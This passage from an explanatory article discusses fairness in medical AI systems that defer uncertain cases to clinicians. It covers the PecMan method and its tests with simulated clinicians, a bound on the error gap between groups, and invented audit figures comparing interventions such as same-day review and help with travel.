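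The same paper presents PecMan, a system for medical images that uses group labels only in training. The developers first train a shared network, giving extra weight to difficult images and to groups whose losses differ from the average. They then add a specialised classifier for each group. A network called the gate assigns each new image to one or more of the classifiers, a clinician or both, and a final network merges their answers. The hospital can set a minimum share of cases for the AI.

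The researchers tested PecMan on skin photographs grouped by the patient's sex, mammograms grouped by age, and two collections of chest X-rays grouped by sex and by race. They scored each system by its AUC, lowered when results differed between groups, and averaged the score over different levels of clinician involvement. PecMan beat the best alternative on every dataset, by 1.1 to 1.6 points out of 100. A version of Madras and colleagues' method also beat ordinary learning to defer on all four datasets, although those two systems differed in other ways.

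The gate does not have to identify the patient's group correctly. When it selected a specialised classifier for a skin photograph, it selected the one for the other sex about 30% of the time. This did limited harm because each classifier also worked fairly well on the other sex. It is unclear whether the approach would work for income, because the gate's only input is the image, and an X-ray may show little about a patient's income.

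All the clinicians in these tests were simulated. They were right 95% of the time on chest X-rays and 98% on skin photographs, and their errors were random. Real clinicians tend to struggle with the same cases as the model, and some omit treatments when they know the model has abstained. Except on mammograms, the simulated clinicians were equally accurate for every group, so the tests do not cover the possibility that poorer patients get worse care when the model abstains.

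The paper's own analysis shows how much this could matter. Imagine that every case went to whichever decision-maker, the model or the clinician, had the lower expected error. The gap between groups that remains in a real system is limited by:

gap in total error ≤ gap with ideal allocation + error added by imperfect allocation

If ideal allocation gave error rates of 4% for higher-income patients and 10% for lower-income patients, and gate errors added at most 1 percentage point in either group, the gap would be between 5 and 7 points. A better gate could remove at most 1 point of that gap. To reduce it further, the hospital would need a better model or better clinicians for lower-income patients.

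### Better records, repeat tests and faster reviews

In the audit example, 100 of the 400 deferred lower-income patients did not return, including 30 who were sick. With the model's 48 wrong answers, the group had 138 errors in all. The table shows how different changes would affect these invented patients:

| Change | Model's errors | Errors on deferred cases | Total errors | Patients making a second visit |
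|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 90 | 138 | 300 |
| Help with travel halves the number who do not return | 48 | 85 | 133 | 350 |
| The same clinicians review every deferred case during the first visit | 48 | 80 | 128 | 0 |
| A repeat test on the spot lets the model answer half the deferred cases, with 8% wrong | 64 | 45 | 109 | 150 |
| Clinicians are wrong about 10% of the patients who return, instead of 20% | 48 | 60 | 108 | 300 |
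| Better clinicians review every deferred case during the first visit | 48 | 40 | 88 | 0 |

Help with travel prevents only five errors because the clinicians are wrong about a fifth of the additional patients who return. Same-day review by the same clinicians prevents ten errors and spares everyone a second visit. Making the review quicker and more accurate produces the largest gain.

More complete records could prevent some deferrals. The warehouse worker in the earlier example would not need another blood test if his new clinic could see the result from his old clinic. But linking records would not help the cleaner with undiagnosed dementia, because there is no diagnosis to share. The Minnesota dementia study used linked records for its larger cohort, and its models still made more errors for people in the most deprived areas.

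A repeat test helps if the first one failed for a temporary reason. In the Scottish eye-screening data, most patients with unreadable photographs had readable ones at their next screening. This suggests that many failures are temporary, but a second photograph taken minutes later might succeed less often than one taken at the next screening. It would also not help patients whose photographs are unreadable because of a cataract, so staff would still need somewhere to send them.

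Two of the eye-screening trials described earlier indirectly support faster reviews. In Rwanda, more patients attended their referral if they got an AI result immediately, and in the United States, far more young people had an eye exam if the clinic offered it at an existing appointment. Both trials tested the benefit of getting an AI result quickly, but neither tested what happens if a clinician quickly reviews a case on which the AI abstained, or if the clinic pays for the patient's journey.

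A hospital could test same-day review without changing its model by randomly assigning deferred patients to either that or the usual referral, then comparing missed illness, attendance and lost working time. It would need income and education data to see who benefited, but not to decide who got the faster review. Offering same-day review to every deferred patient would avoid the legal difficulties of setting separate thresholds for different groups, and would most help patients who find it hardest to return for a second visit.
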